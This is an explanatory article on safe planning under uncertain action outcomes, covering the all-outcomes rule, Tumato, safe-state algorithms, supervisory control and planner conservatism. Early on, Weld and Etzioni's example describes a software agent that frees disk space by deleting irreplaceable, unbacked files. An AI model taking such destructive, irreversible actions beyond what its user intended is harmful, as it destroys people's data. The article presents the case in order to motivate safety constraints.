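# Safe planning when every foreseeable outcome must satisfy the safety constraints

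## The rule and a worked example

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, software called a planner works out in advance which actions will bring an agent to a goal. The agent may be a robot or a program. Safe planning adds safety constraints that the agent must respect along the way, such as never driving into a person. Checking these constraints is fairly easy when the planner can predict exactly what each action will do. When it cannot, it needs a rule for actions that would probably turn out well but might not. Under a strict rule, called the all-outcomes rule, the planner may use an action only if every foreseeable outcome of that action satisfies the safety constraints.

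A *state* describes the world at one moment, including only the facts that matter for the task. For a robot that carries parts between machines in a factory, the state might record where the robot is, whether its battery is low and whether it is carrying anything. An *action*, such as driving to the charger, takes the world from one state to another. Actions do not always succeed, so the planner's model lists the states that may result from each action in each state. That list is the *outcome set*, and an outcome is *foreseeable* if it is on the list. Any other outcome is *unforeseen*, even if it looks obvious afterwards. A *goal* is a condition the agent should bring about. A *safety constraint* is a condition on states that must hold whatever the goal is, and a state that violates one is a *fail state*.

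The simplest plan is a fixed sequence of actions, which works only while everything goes as intended. If the third action can leave the agent in any of four places, the fourth action has to depend on where the agent is. The planner then has to produce a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state the agent may be in.

### Constraints that rank above the user's order

The idea of a constraint that outranks the goal is older than the planners that apply it to uncertain actions. Weld and Etzioni (1994) named *The First Law of Robotics* after Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and asked what a planner would need to obey a similar law. In one of their examples, a software agent is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape, because nobody had told it what it must not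 do while carrying out the order.

Weld and Etzioni's remedy is a type of constraint called *dont-disturb*. It takes a logical sentence, and a plan satisfies it if every instance of the sentence that holds in the initial state W₀ also holds in the state Wⱼ after each action j. In the disk example, the sentence is that every file either is on the backup tape or still exists. The constraint takes priority over the user's order, so the agent should decline the job if the only way to free the disk space is to delete files that aren't backed up. Weld and Etzioni also define a weaker *restore* constraint, for things like closing drawers and recompressing files after use. The agent has to satisfy it only at the end of the plan, and the user's order overrides it if the two conflict.

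The planner enforces the constraints while it builds the plan. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint and computes the circumstances in which that effect would break the constraint. For example, deleting the file paper.tex breaks the backup constraint if paper.tex is not on tape. The planner can respond to such a threat in four ways. It can *disavow* the threat if the effect already held at the start, since the action then changes nothing. If the effect occurs only under some condition, it can *confront* the threat by making sure that the condition is false when the action runs. It can *evade* the threat by making sure that the effect doesn't break the constraint when it occurs. If none of these works, it must *refuse* the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

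Disavowing does not work for paper.tex because the file exists at the start, and confronting does not work because deletion removes the file unconditionally. The remaining options are to archive the file and then delete it, or to leave it alone.

The check takes little computation: for each constraint, the time grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. But Weld and Etzioni state that it relies on strong assumptions. The agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, nothing else in the world causes change, and every action has one fully predictable effect. Under those assumptions, a plan produces exactly one sequence of states, and the plan is safe if that sequence contains no new violation. Planning research has continued to refine this setting. For example, *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, by Steinmetz, Hoffmann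 and colleagues, studies conditions that must stay false throughout a plan and develops ways for the planner to learn from its own search which states to avoid.

### Actions with several outcomes

The assumption that each action has one predictable effect often fails for robots, because wheels slip, loads weigh more than expected, and doors turn out to be shut. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016), in *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Models*, call the assumption unrealistic and let each action lead to a set of states. Nau (2022), in *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Domain Models*, gives three reasons why an action may have more than one outcome: the action misfires, something outside the agent intervenes, or the process is inherently uncertain.

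*Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2023) combines such actions with strict safety constraints. It extends Tumato, a planner by Hoang Tung Dinh and colleagues that translates a description of a robot and its task into a large set of constraints. A general-purpose solver then computes a complete policy, with an entry for every state, before the robot moves. The original Tumato assumed that every action had a single certain effect. The 2023 version gives each action one *nominal* effect, which is the intended result, and any number of *alternative* effects, which are unintended results that may occur instead.

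Their example is a battery-powered robot with a small conveyor belt on top, which carries workpieces around a demonstration factory where people also work. Four variables describe its state: location (corridor, charger, workstation 1 or workstation 2), battery (low or ok), load (loaded or free) and conveyor (on or off). That makes 32 states. The user lists the actions with their preconditions and effects. Six of the eight are enough to show how the rule works:

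| Action | Precondition | Nominal effect | Alternative effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to workstation 1 | in the corridor | at workstation 1 | still in the corridor |
| Move to workstation 2 | in the corridor | at workstation 2 | none |
| Move to charger | in the corridor | at the charger | none |
| Move to corridor | anywhere else | in the corridor | none |
| Receive workpiece | at workstation 1, free | conveyor on, loaded | conveyor on, free; or conveyor off, free |
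| Stop conveyor | conveyor on | conveyor off | none |

Any variable not listed in an effect keeps its value. The user can also specify how long each action takes and which parts of the robot it uses, so that two actions never use the same motors at the same time. Goals are ranked by priority, and each has a condition: charge the battery if it is low, unload the robot if it is loaded, and fetch something if the robot is free.

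The safety constraints are *state rules*. The factory robot has one, which requires its conveyor to be off whenever the robot is in the corridor or at the charger, because a running belt could drop workpieces near people. In the original Tumato, the user had to use *reaction rules* for the same protection. These require or forbid a particular action in a particular situation, so the user had to think of every combination of state and action that might end badly, and revise the list whenever the robot gained a new ability. With a state rule, the user describes the bad situation once, and the planner finds the actions that lead to it.

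The planner does so with one test. An action *a* is allowed in a state *s* under the following condition:

*allowed(a, s)* ⇔ for every effect *e* in *effect(a, s)*, *e* satisfies all state rules

Here *effect(a, s)* contains the nominal effect and all the alternative ones. In its plainest form, the all-outcomes rule excludes an action if any outcome in this set is unsafe, however many of the others are safe. The test therefore has to cover several possible futures at once. Vermaelen and Holvoet point out in *LTL Semantics for Tumato* that linear temporal logic, a standard notation for properties of a single sequence of states, cannot express this. A branching-time logic suits the test better because it can express that a property holds on every branch.

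Suppose the robot is at workstation 2, carrying nothing, with its conveyor running, and its goal is to fetch a workpiece from workstation 1. Driving off would put it in the corridor with the belt still running, which the test rules out, so the policy has the robot stop the conveyor first. The robot is mechanically able to stop the belt and drive off at the same time, because the two actions use different parts. But either action might take effect first, and if the drive does, the robot will be in the corridor with the belt running. The planner treats that ordering as a possible outcome, so it permits only the stop.

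### The rule on a grid

Vermaelen and Holvoet also give a smaller example that shows how restrictive the rule is. An agent moves on a 5 by 5 grid whose outer cells are unsafe because there may be a staircase or a wall beyond them. The agent can move one step up, down, left or right, but it may drift one cell to either side as it advances. Cells are written as (row, column), counting from the top left. A move right from (3,2) is meant to end in (3,3) but may end in (2,3) or (4,3).

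All three of those cells are inside the safe area, so the rule permits the move. Now suppose the agent did drift, and stands in (2,3). Another move right would normally take it to (2,4), which is safe, and a drift downwards would put it in (3,4), which is safe as well. A drift upwards would end in (1,4), on the outer edge. The rule forbids the move, even though two of its three outcomes are harmless and the intended one is among them. Applying the same test to every cell gives the following permitted moves:

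| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | none | none | down | none | none |
| **Row 2** | none | none | down | none | none |
| **Row 3** | right | right | all four | left | left |
| **Row 4** | none | none | up | none | none |
| **Row 5** | none | none | up | none | none |

Sixteen of the 25 cells have no permitted move. Twelve of these are on the unsafe edge, but the other four, (2,2), (2,4), (4,2) and (4,4), are safe. If moves were predictable, an agent could travel between any two of the nine inner cells without touching the edge, but the possibility of drifting by even one cell removes that freedom.

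### Goals on nominal outcomes, safety on all of them

Tumato considers only nominal effects when it searches for a way to the goal, but every effect when it checks safety. Suppose the goal is cell (3,4). An agent that moves down from (2,3) may drift into it, but the planner ignores that possibility when it searches for a way to the goal, because a plan that needs a lucky slip is a poor one. The unlucky slip into (1,4) is no more likely, but the planner must allow for it because an unintended outcome can do harm even when it is too unreliable to be useful.

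The search for the goal can ignore alternative effects because the complete policy has an entry for every state where a foreseeable slip could leave the agent, so the agent can carry on from there. Whether it ever reaches the goal depends on an assumption of fairness, that an action the agent repeats will eventually have its nominal effect. Vermaelen and Holvoet argue by contradiction that this assumption is sufficient. If the agent wandered forever without reaching the goal, one of the states it kept returning to would be the closest to the goal. The policy's action in that state has a nominal effect that brings the agent closer still, so the agent could remain stuck only if that effect never occurred, which fairness rules out.

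The fairness assumption can be false. A robot too weak to climb a slope will fail on every attempt, and Vermaelen and Holvoet say that the developer must then change the model or the machine. The robot makes no progress in that case, but the safety check does not depend on fairness, because it covers every listed effect, including failure.

### Planning without probabilities

None of this uses probabilities. Vermaelen and Holvoet argue that alternative outcomes occur too sporadically for anyone to estimate their probabilities accurately, and that in a changing environment the estimates would need constant updating. They concede in a footnote that a developer who has accurate values would do better with a Markov decision process, a model that gives each outcome of each action a probability. Their argument for the rule therefore depends largely on missing data. Nau (2025), in *Acting with Nondeterministic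 Models*, gives a second reason alongside this one: a designer may simply want a policy that is guaranteed to work for all possible outcomes, which would still be a reason to use the rule if accurate probabilities were available.

The rule doesn't use probabilities, but somebody still has to judge which outcomes to put on the list. A listed outcome that violates the safety constraints rules out an action whether it occurs once in a million attempts or every second time. An outcome left off the list has no effect on which actions are allowed.

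Two alternative rules use probabilities. *Maximising expected utility* means giving each outcome a value, weighting the values by probability and choosing the action with the highest total, so a large enough benefit can outweigh a chance of harm. A *risk threshold*, or chance constraint, permits a plan if its probability of violating a constraint is at most a stated figure. If the drift from (2,3) into (1,4) had a probability of one in a thousand, a threshold of one in a hundred would permit that single move. Weld and Etzioni considered utilities but rejected them because of the computation required. A planner that wants the best plan may have to examine every plan, whereas one that only has to satisfy its constraints can stop at the first plan that satisfies them.

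### After an unforeseen event

The guarantee covers only the outcomes on the list. If somebody shoves the robot, or a fault switches its conveyor on in the corridor, the robot may immediately be in a fail state that no policy could have prevented. For such events, Vermaelen and Holvoet promise only that the policy has an entry that leads back to safety.

This follows from the formula, which tests the state after the action and takes no account of whether the state before it was safe. A robot in the corridor with its belt running may therefore only do things that end the violation. Stopping the belt qualifies. So does driving to workstation 2, where a running belt breaks no rule. Driving to workstation 1 does not, because that action has an alternative effect, a blocked workstation, which would leave the robot in the corridor with the belt still on. If several actions would restore safety,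 the planner compares their durations, and since stopping the belt has a duration of 1 and driving to a workstation 10, it chooses the stop. (The paper names driving to the charger as the slower alternative, but its own state rule covers the charger too, so that drive would leave the violation in place.)

Weld and Etzioni's constraints are more lenient about existing violations than Tumato's state rules. A dont-disturb constraint only forbids the agent to create new violations. If a file that should be private is already readable when the agent receives its order, the agent does not have to protect it. Tumato's state rules require the robot to correct a violation with its next action, whoever caused it.

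The rule requires the agent to return to safety in its very next move. On the grid, an agent pushed into (3,1) can move right and be safe again whichever way it drifts. An agent in the corner cell (1,1) cannot reach safety in a single move, so the planner finds no entry for that cell. It then reports the cell to the developer and produces no policy unless the developer adds an assumption that excludes the cell. *Safe Behavior Specification and Planning for Autonomous Robotic Systems in Uncertain Environments* (Vermaelen, 2023) lists recovery over several steps as an open problem that came up in the work with the factory robot.

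Looking only one step ahead also causes trouble when nothing unforeseen happens. In (3,3), one step from the goal at (3,4), the rule permits a move right because its foreseeable outcomes, (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4), are all inside the safe area. But an agent that drifts into (2,4) has no permitted move left, and standing still is not one of its four actions. The developer could assume that the agent is never in the corner, but the same assumption about (2,4) would be false because the permitted move from (3,3) can lead there.

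## Proofs about looking further than one step

The one-step test checks each outcome against the constraints but does not cover what the agent can do afterwards. It therefore lets an agent on the grid drift from the centre into (2,4), where it has no permitted move.

Planning theory therefore uses a stronger notion of safety. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) calls a state *safe* if some policy, followed from that state, keeps the agent out of every fail state whichever foreseeable outcomes occur. All other states make up the *unsafe region*, which includes the fail states and also states like (2,4) that are not fail states themselves but from which no policy can guarantee avoiding one.

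With this notion, the rule needs only a small change. The planner still looks one step ahead, but it rejects any action that could lead into the unsafe region, not only those that could lead to a fail state. Every safe state has at least one action that passes this test, because the first action of a safe policy can only lead to states from which the rest of that policy is safe. An agent that starts in a safe state therefore never runs out of permitted actions.

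The same distinction helps locate mistakes. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, call a decision a *fault* if it can take the agent from a safe state into an unsafe one. They test policies learned from experience, which come without guarantees. If a simulated car accelerates towards a wall 27 steps after turning a corner, the fault is the acceleration, not the turn, because the car could still have avoided the wall after turning.

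### A recursion for safe states

To find the unsafe region, the planner gives every state *s* a value *V(s)* of 0 or 1, according to the following recursion:

*V(s)* = 1, if *s* is a fail state

*V(s)* = min over actions *a* of [ max over outcomes *s′* of *a* in *s* of *V(s′)* ], otherwise

An action's value is the maximum over its possible outcomes, so a single unsafe outcome gives it the value 1. A state's value is the minimum over its available actions, so a single action with no unsafe outcome gives the state the value 0. A state is safe exactly when its value is 0.

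The recursion alone does not determine the values, because giving every state the value 1 would also satisfy it, so the result depends on the starting values. The planner starts with 1 for the fail states and 0 for everything else, then applies the recursion until nothing changes. Values can only rise from 0 to 1, so with *n* states, at most *n* rounds change any value. After *k* rounds, a value of 0 means that the agent can guarantee avoiding the fail states for at least *k* more steps. The one-step test corresponds to stopping after the first round.

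The recursion also describes a game between two players. One picks the actions, the other picks the outcomes, and the second player wins if the agent ever enters a fail state. A safe policy is a winning strategy for the first player. Schmalz and Jain point out that this game is consistent with the fairness assumption that Tumato needs for reaching goals, even though the second player can pick the unlucky drift every time. The second player needs only a finite run of unlucky outcomes to win, and fairness rules out only bad luck that lasts forever.

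### The grid run backwards

Schmalz and Jain adapt a method from the theory of such games, which they call Prop-U. It starts from the fail states and spreads unsafety backwards:

1. Mark every fail state as unsafe and put it in a queue.
2. Take a state out of the queue. Find every action, in any state, that has this state among its outcomes, and cross that action off.
3. If this leaves some state with no actions, mark that state as unsafe and put it in the queue.
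4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

Every state that is unmarked when the method finishes is safe. Such a state must have an action that the method never crossed off, and none of that action's outcomes is marked. An agent that always picks such an action therefore stays in unmarked states forever, and it never reaches a fail state because every fail state is marked. Conversely, every marked state is unsafe, because the method marks a state only when each of its actions can lead to a state already known to be unsafe.

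On the grid, where the agent has four moves and no way of standing still, the marks spread like this:

| Stage | Cells marked unsafe | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | the 16 edge cells | they are fail states |
| 1 | (2,2), (2,4), (4,2), (4,4) | every move can end on the edge |
| 2 | (3,3) | every move can end in an inner corner |
| 3 | (2,3), (3,2), (3,4), (4,3) | three moves can end on the edge, and the fourth can end in (3,3) |

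No safe cell is left. The one-step test permits moves from five of the inner cells, but none of them leads to a cell where the agent can be sure of surviving. At best, a policy can guarantee two further moves, starting from one of the four cells beside the centre. Moving right from (3,3) is not a fault in Jain and colleagues' sense, because the centre was already unsafe and no other move would have been better.

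Marking a state unsafe means only that no policy can guarantee safety from there. An agent that moves back and forth between the unsafe states (3,3) and (3,4) will not violate the safety constraints as long as it never drifts.

### How long the calculation takes

Prop-U's running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions in the model, where a transition is a combination of a state, an action and one possible outcome. The nine inner cells of the grid have 9 × 4 × 3 = 108 transitions.

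The difficulty is the size of the model. Planners describe states by variables, and each extra variable multiplies the number of states. The largest problems Schmalz and Jain tried have up to 80 whole-number variables, each bounded by 70, which allows well over 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Prop-U ran out of memory while listing the fail states. With binary decision diagrams, which represent sets of states in compressed form, the listing finished, but the diagrams grew too large after a few steps of spreading.

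TarjanSafe, the method that Jain and colleagues found most effective, searches forwards from the state whose safety is being checked. It picks an action, follows each outcome, and repeats this from the resulting states. If it returns to a state already on its current path, it provisionally accepts the loop, because an agent can cycle forever through states that violate no safety constraint. If an outcome is unsafe, it goes back and tries another action. When its first choices are good, it visits only the states that one safe policy can reach, which may be a tiny part of the model.

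Its weakness is that it confirms the states in a loop as safe only when it has finished with the state where the loop begins. Until then it may examine the same state again along every path that leads there. Schmalz and Jain construct a problem with *d* layers of two states each, in which an action can lead to either state of the next layer and the last layer leads back to the start. With 30 layers there are only 62 states, but there are more than a billion paths, and TarjanSafe goes through all of them. (They put the worst case at 2ᵐ or more, where *m* is the number of actions. Since their example has 2*d* + 2 actions and 2ᵈ paths, it strictly shows growth of about 2ᵐᐟ², which is still exponential.)

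The paper's own method, iPI, is a form of *policy iteration*, which starts with some policy and repairs it. Each pass follows the current policy from the initial state. When iPI finds an unsafe outcome, it switches to another action, and it marks a state as unsafe once that state has no other actions left. Passes repeat until one meets no unsafe state or the initial state is marked. Each unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state, so there can be no more passes than states.

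| Method | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | number of fail states | number of transitions |
| TarjanSafe | number of states that the smallest safe policy can reach | exponential |
| iPI | number of states that the smallest safe policy can reach | number of transitions × number of states |

In experiments on scaled-up versions of the problems from Jain and colleagues, iPI and TarjanSafe took about the same time, and iPI settled almost every case within a second. Schmalz and Jain then added a problem modelled on the video game *Flappy Bird*. A bird moves up or down past fixed obstacles, may or may not advance with each move, and returns to the left side whenever it reaches the right. A safe policy must keep it flying in a loop forever. On this problem, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's when the state being checked was safe.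 When the state was unsafe, the running times differed little because both methods found the proof before exploring many paths.

A planner can often decide whether a state is safe without computing the whole unsafe region. The polynomial guarantee for iPI is limited because it is polynomial in the number of states, which may be astronomically large.

### The value of a reliable stop

Suppose the agent on the grid also has a fifth action, standing still, whose only outcome is its current cell. When Prop-U runs again, the inner corners lose their four moves as before, but they keep the fifth action. The spreading therefore stops at the edge, and all nine inner cells are safe.

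The same argument works in any model where the agent has a *safe default action*, one that is always available and never leads to a fail state. Repeating that action is a safe policy from every state that violates no constraint, so the unsafe region contains only the fail states. The planner therefore needs only the one-step test.

That makes the default action a convenient assumption, but it needs checking. If an agent that tries to stand still may slip one cell up, down, left or right, it could slip from an inner corner onto the edge, so the corners are unsafe again. From the centre it can slip only into one of the four cells beside it. From each of those, the move inwards ends in the centre or in another of the four. The agent can therefore stay within these five cells indefinitely, even though it can't reliably stand still. There are nine safe cells if the agent can stop reliably, five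 if it may slip when it tries to stop, and none if it has no stop action.

The possible outcomes of stopping a real machine depend on its speed, the surface and what is nearby, and automated cars have sometimes caused harm by stopping where they did. A designer should therefore list the outcomes of the default action as carefully as those of any other action.

Stopping also doesn't bring the agent closer to the goal. An agent that drifts into (2,4) is safe but stuck, because standing still is the only permitted action there. Every move from the centre can end in a corner, and every route to the goal at (3,4) may pass through the centre. No policy can therefore guarantee that the agent both stays safe and reaches the goal, wherever else on the grid it starts.

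### Tumato's demand for a complete policy

Tumato returns a policy only if the policy has an entry for every valid state, meaning every combination of variable values that the developer hasn't excluded by an assumption. Vermaelen and Holvoet rely on this condition instead of having Tumato compute the unsafe region.

This gives lasting safety by induction. The agent's first action has passed the one-step test, so every foreseeable next state satisfies all the state rules. If the next state is valid, the policy has an entry for it, and the action in that entry has also passed the test. The same holds for each later state. When Tumato finds a complete policy and no foreseeable outcome leads out of the valid states, it has in effect proved that every valid state that satisfies the state rules is safe.

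The factory robot model meets this requirement, but the grid without a stop does not. The refusal is correct in that grid because it has no safe cells.

In other cases the demand is stricter than lasting safety requires. A safe policy only needs actions for the states it can reach. On the grid with a reliable stop, an agent in (3,3) can remain there, so a method that checks reachable states, such as iPI, would declare (3,3) safe. Tumato would still return no policy for the full set of 25 cells. In twelve of the edge cells, no action restores safety in one step, since standing still leaves the violation in place. In the four inner corners, the only permitted action is to stand still, so the agent cannot reach the goal, and Tumato requires a way to the goal from every valid state.

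The developer could exclude the edge cells by assumption. This is harmless as long as nothing unforeseen happens, because permitted actions never lead from the inner cells to the edge. Excluding the corners as well would break the induction for any policy that moves out of the centre.

Requiring a policy to cover every state helps after an unforeseen event, when a policy that covers only reachable states may not specify an action. But covering every state takes time. Vermaelen and Holvoet report that it took 2 to 3 seconds on an ordinary dual-core processor for the factory robot's 32 states, and about 75 seconds for a model with 2,688 valid states.

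### Why there is a largest safe region

A short argument shows that regions that are each safe to stay in can always be combined into one safe region, so a planner never has to choose between them.

A set of states is *self-contained* if it includes no fail state and every state in it has at least one action whose outcomes all lie in the set. An agent can stay in such a set forever. The union of two self-contained sets is also self-contained, because each state in the union came from one of the two sets, and the action that kept the agent inside that set also keeps it inside the union. The union of all self-contained sets in the model is therefore the largest one, and it consists of exactly the safe states. On the grid without a stop, the largest self-contained set is empty.

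Each safe state therefore has a single list of permitted actions, those whose outcomes are all safe. Any policy that keeps to these lists is safe. The lists also include every action that a safe policy could use, because a policy that uses an action with an unsafe outcome cannot guarantee safety. So the planner can work out the lists once, before it is given a goal, and then choose freely among the permitted actions.

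The argument assumes the agent always knows which state it is in. When two self-contained sets call for different actions in two states the agent can't tell apart, joining the sets no longer works.

### Supervisors that forbid as little as possible

Control theory had this result long before the work on learned policies. Ramadge and Wonham's 1987 paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, reduced the design of a controller to finding the largest set of behaviours that is both legal and enforceable. It studied systems that change through separate events, such as a machine finishing a part or breaking down. The controller, called the *supervisor*, can only disable certain events. Others, such as a breakdown or a lost message, are uncontrollable, and they correspond to a planner's unintended outcomes.

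Ramadge and Wonham's survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) states the central condition as follows. Let *L* be all the sequences of events that the system can physically produce, and let *K* be the sequences that the specification allows. Write K̄ for all the beginnings of sequences in *K*, and Σᵤ for the uncontrollable events. Then *K* is *controllable* if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

If the system has followed an allowed sequence so far and an uncontrollable event can occur next, the sequence with that event added must still be the beginning of an allowed sequence. A specification that fails this condition cannot be enforced as it stands, because an event that nobody can prevent might violate it.

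The supervisor must then enforce something narrower. The union of two controllable sets of sequences is also controllable, so there is again a largest one within the specification. The *least restrictive* supervisor enforces this largest set, allowing an event unless uncontrollable events could afterwards break the specification. Wonham and Ramadge showed in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* that, for systems with finitely many states, repeated cuts find this set in a finite number of rounds, at most *m* × *n* if the models of the system and the specification have *m* and *n* states.

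Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is for one animal only, and the supervisor can close every door except one cat door between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always remain possible for the cat to return to room 2 and the mouse to room 4, where they started. If the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3, they are still apart, but the supervisor can't stop the cat from entering room 3. It therefore has to close doors earlier to keep the animals from reaching those positions, just as a planner on the grid has to keep the agent out of the corners.

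Under the resulting strategy, if the cat leaves room 2 first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in room 4 and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in room 2 and lets the mouse use rooms 0, 3 and 4, from which it can get back.

Safety constraints alone don't guarantee that both animals can always return home, so this is a separate requirement. Closing both animals' doors at the start would keep them apart for ever, but would be as useless as standing still in a corner of the grid. Ramadge and Wonham call a system *nonblocking* if it can always go on to complete a task, and they look for supervisors that preserve this property.

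A largest solution may not exist when messages between the system and the supervisor arrive late, or when several events happen at the same instant. A designer may then have to choose between supervisors that forbid different things.

### Keeping a system inside a region for ever

A still earlier version comes from the control of continuous quantities, such as temperatures and positions. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) asked how a controller can keep a system within prescribed limits at every moment up to a fixed final time. They assumed that disturbances stay within known bounds but assigned them no probabilities. They treated Nature as an adversary that chooses the worst disturbance after seeing what the controller has done. They suggested possible uses in spacecraft re-entry and in chemical processes that must avoid a critical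 region.

Their calculation runs backwards in time. At each step, it first shrinks the target region to leave room for the worst disturbance, then finds the states from which some control action can reach the shrunken region.

Suppose a controller must keep a number between −10 and 10, and a disturbance adds or subtracts up to 1 at every step. The controller must then aim for the range from −9 to 9. If it can add or subtract up to 3, it can reach that range from anywhere between −10 and 10, so it can keep the number within the limits forever. If it can add or subtract only up to 0.5, it can reach that range only from between −9.5 and 9.5. The range of safe starting values shrinks by another 0.5 on each side with every further step that the controller has to guarantee, and by 20 steps no starting value is safe.

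In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, Bertsekas (1972) removed the final time from the problem. He defined an operation *R* that keeps only the states in a region *Z* from which some control action holds the system in *Z* at the next step, whatever the disturbance. A controller can keep the system in a region *X* for ever, from any starting point in *X*, exactly when *R(X)* = *X*. Control engineers now call such a region a *robust invariant set*. Bertsekas proved that any region containing a robust invariant set contains a largest one. He also proved that a fixed rule from states to actions works whenever a rule that changes over time would, so the controller needs no clock or memory.

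Applying *R* repeatedly is the continuous counterpart of spreading unsafety backwards. It reaches the largest invariant set after a finite number of applications if there are finitely many states and actions, but may never reach it if there are infinitely many. For example, in some state the agent might be able to choose any whole number and then survive for exactly that many steps. No finite number of applications of *R* removes this state, because the agent can outlast any deadline set in advance, even though it eventually fails whatever number it chooses.

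Bertsekas gave his own counterexample and a condition that rules out such cases. In many practical systems, they are ruled out if the region and the sets of possible controls are closed and bounded and the system responds continuously. The problem does not arise for the planners described here because their models are finite.

### Inevitable collisions

Roboticists call an unsafe state an *inevitable collision state* if the robot will eventually hit something whatever it does. This condition is stricter than being unsafe on the grid, where the agent might still escape by luck, but the two are equivalent when every action has a single predictable outcome.

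Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018), in *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, apply the all-outcomes rule to robots whose movements are predictable but whose surroundings are partly unseen, so the uncertainty is about where the fixed obstacles are. The rule then covers possible maps instead of possible results: their *safe policy* must choose actions that avoid a collision in every environment consistent with what the robot has sensed so far.

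Janson and colleagues give the example of a robot whose stopping distance at top speed is longer than its sensor range. If there are no obstacles, the fastest way to reach the goal is to accelerate to full speed and go straight there. But if there is an obstacle far enough along the way, the robot will hit it even if it brakes as soon as it detects it. They call accelerating to full speed inherently unsafe even when earlier information suggests that the way is clear, because the robot can't confirm this in time to stop.

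They do, however, let the robot use its guesses about the unseen area to choose the safe action that looks quickest, but not to decide whether an action is safe. The guarantee against collisions therefore holds even if the guesses are wrong. In a similar way, Tumato plans towards the goal using nominal outcomes but checks safety against all outcomes.

A robot travelling at *v* metres per second that can brake at *a* metres per second squared needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second with *a* = 5, it needs 40 metres. If its sensors reach only 30 metres, it may already be in an inevitable collision state when a wall comes into view. Below about 17 metres per second, it can always stop within the distance it has seen to be clear, so braking is a safe default action.

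## Proofs about why the rule makes planners over-cautious

The all-outcomes rule often forbids actions that would have turned out safe. *Conservatism* is the useful behaviour an agent loses as a result. Part of this loss is unavoidable for any planner that follows the rule. The rest comes from how the planner represents its uncertainty, and a better model or more information can reduce it.

### Adding an outcome or a constraint

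Let *O(s, a)* be the outcome set of action *a* in state *s*, and let *C* be the set of states that satisfy every safety constraint. The rule permits *a* in *s* exactly when *O(s, a)* ⊆ *C*. Now suppose a designer adds outcomes, so that the outcome set grows to *O′(s, a)*, and adds constraints, so that *C* shrinks to *C′*. If an action passes the new test, then

*O(s, a)* ⊆ *O′(s, a)* ⊆ *C′* ⊆ *C*

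and it passed the old test as well. Adding outcomes or constraints can therefore remove permitted actions but never create one.

For lasting safety, too, adding an outcome or a fail state can enlarge the unsafe region but cannot shrink it. This is because, in the recursion for safe states, an extra outcome never lowers an action's maximum, and an extra fail state never lowers a value. To give the agent back some freedom, the designer has to delete an outcome, drop a constraint or add an action, such as a reliable stop.

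The proof gives the direction of the change but not its size, and a small addition by the designer can have a large effect. Suppose the agent on the grid has no stop action and may drift, but only to its own right. A move right from (2,2) then ends in (2,3) or (3,3), both inside the safe area. Each of the nine inner cells has a move like this, so all nine are safe. If the agent may also drift to its left, which adds one outcome per move, none of the nine is safe.

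### Remote outcomes and large benefits

The condition *O(s, a)* ⊆ *C* contains no probabilities, so an unsafe outcome rules out an action however unlikely it is. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue that requiring near-certain safety is too restrictive in most environments, because some very unlikely series of events could nearly always break the machine. For example, a gust could always crash a robot helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. If its designer listed every physically possible outcome, the rule would therefore never allow it to take off.

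The condition also ignores benefits. If the constraint covers a file, Weld and Etzioni's software agent must refuse to delete it without a backup, no matter how urgently the user needs the disk space or how little the file is worth. Philosophers similarly object that absolute moral prohibitions seem to forbid almost everything if they rule out any risk of a violation.

More accurate modelling does not fix this kind of conservatism, because the rule does not use probabilities. A designer who knows that an outcome has a probability of one in a billion can only choose whether to list it.

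### Runs of bad luck that cannot occur together

The possible outcomes of one step often depend on what happened earlier. A planner that lists outcomes separately for each state and action ignores this dependence, so it guards against sequences that the real system could not produce.

Researchers have studied the effect in *robust Markov decision processes*. These replace the single estimated probability of each outcome with an *uncertainty set* of probabilities that the true ones might equal, and the planner looks for the policy that does best under the worst member of the set. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, solve such problems backwards in time. If *cₜ(i, a)* is the cost of action *a* in state *i* at time *t*, and *P(i, a)* is the uncertainty set for that action, the worst-case expected cost from then on is

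*vₜ(i)* = min over actions *a* of [ *cₜ(i, a)* + max over *p* in *P(i, a)* of Σⱼ *p(j)* *vₜ₊₁(j)* ]

The all-outcomes rule is the extreme case. Suppose that entering a fail state costs 1 and ends the run, that nothing else has a cost, and that *P(i, a)* contains every probability distribution over the outcome set. The maximum then occurs when all the probability is on the worst outcome, which gives the recursion for safe states.

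This calculation treats each step separately, so it is valid only if the worst choice at one state and action doesn't restrict the choices elsewhere. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, calls this property *rectangularity* and proves that the main results about ordinary Markov decision processes carry over when it holds. Nilim and El Ghaoui find that, with suitable uncertainty sets, rectangularity makes robust planning almost as fast as ordinary planning. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also presents it as the assumption that makes optimal policies efficient to compute, and discusses several kinds of uncertainty set that don't have this property.

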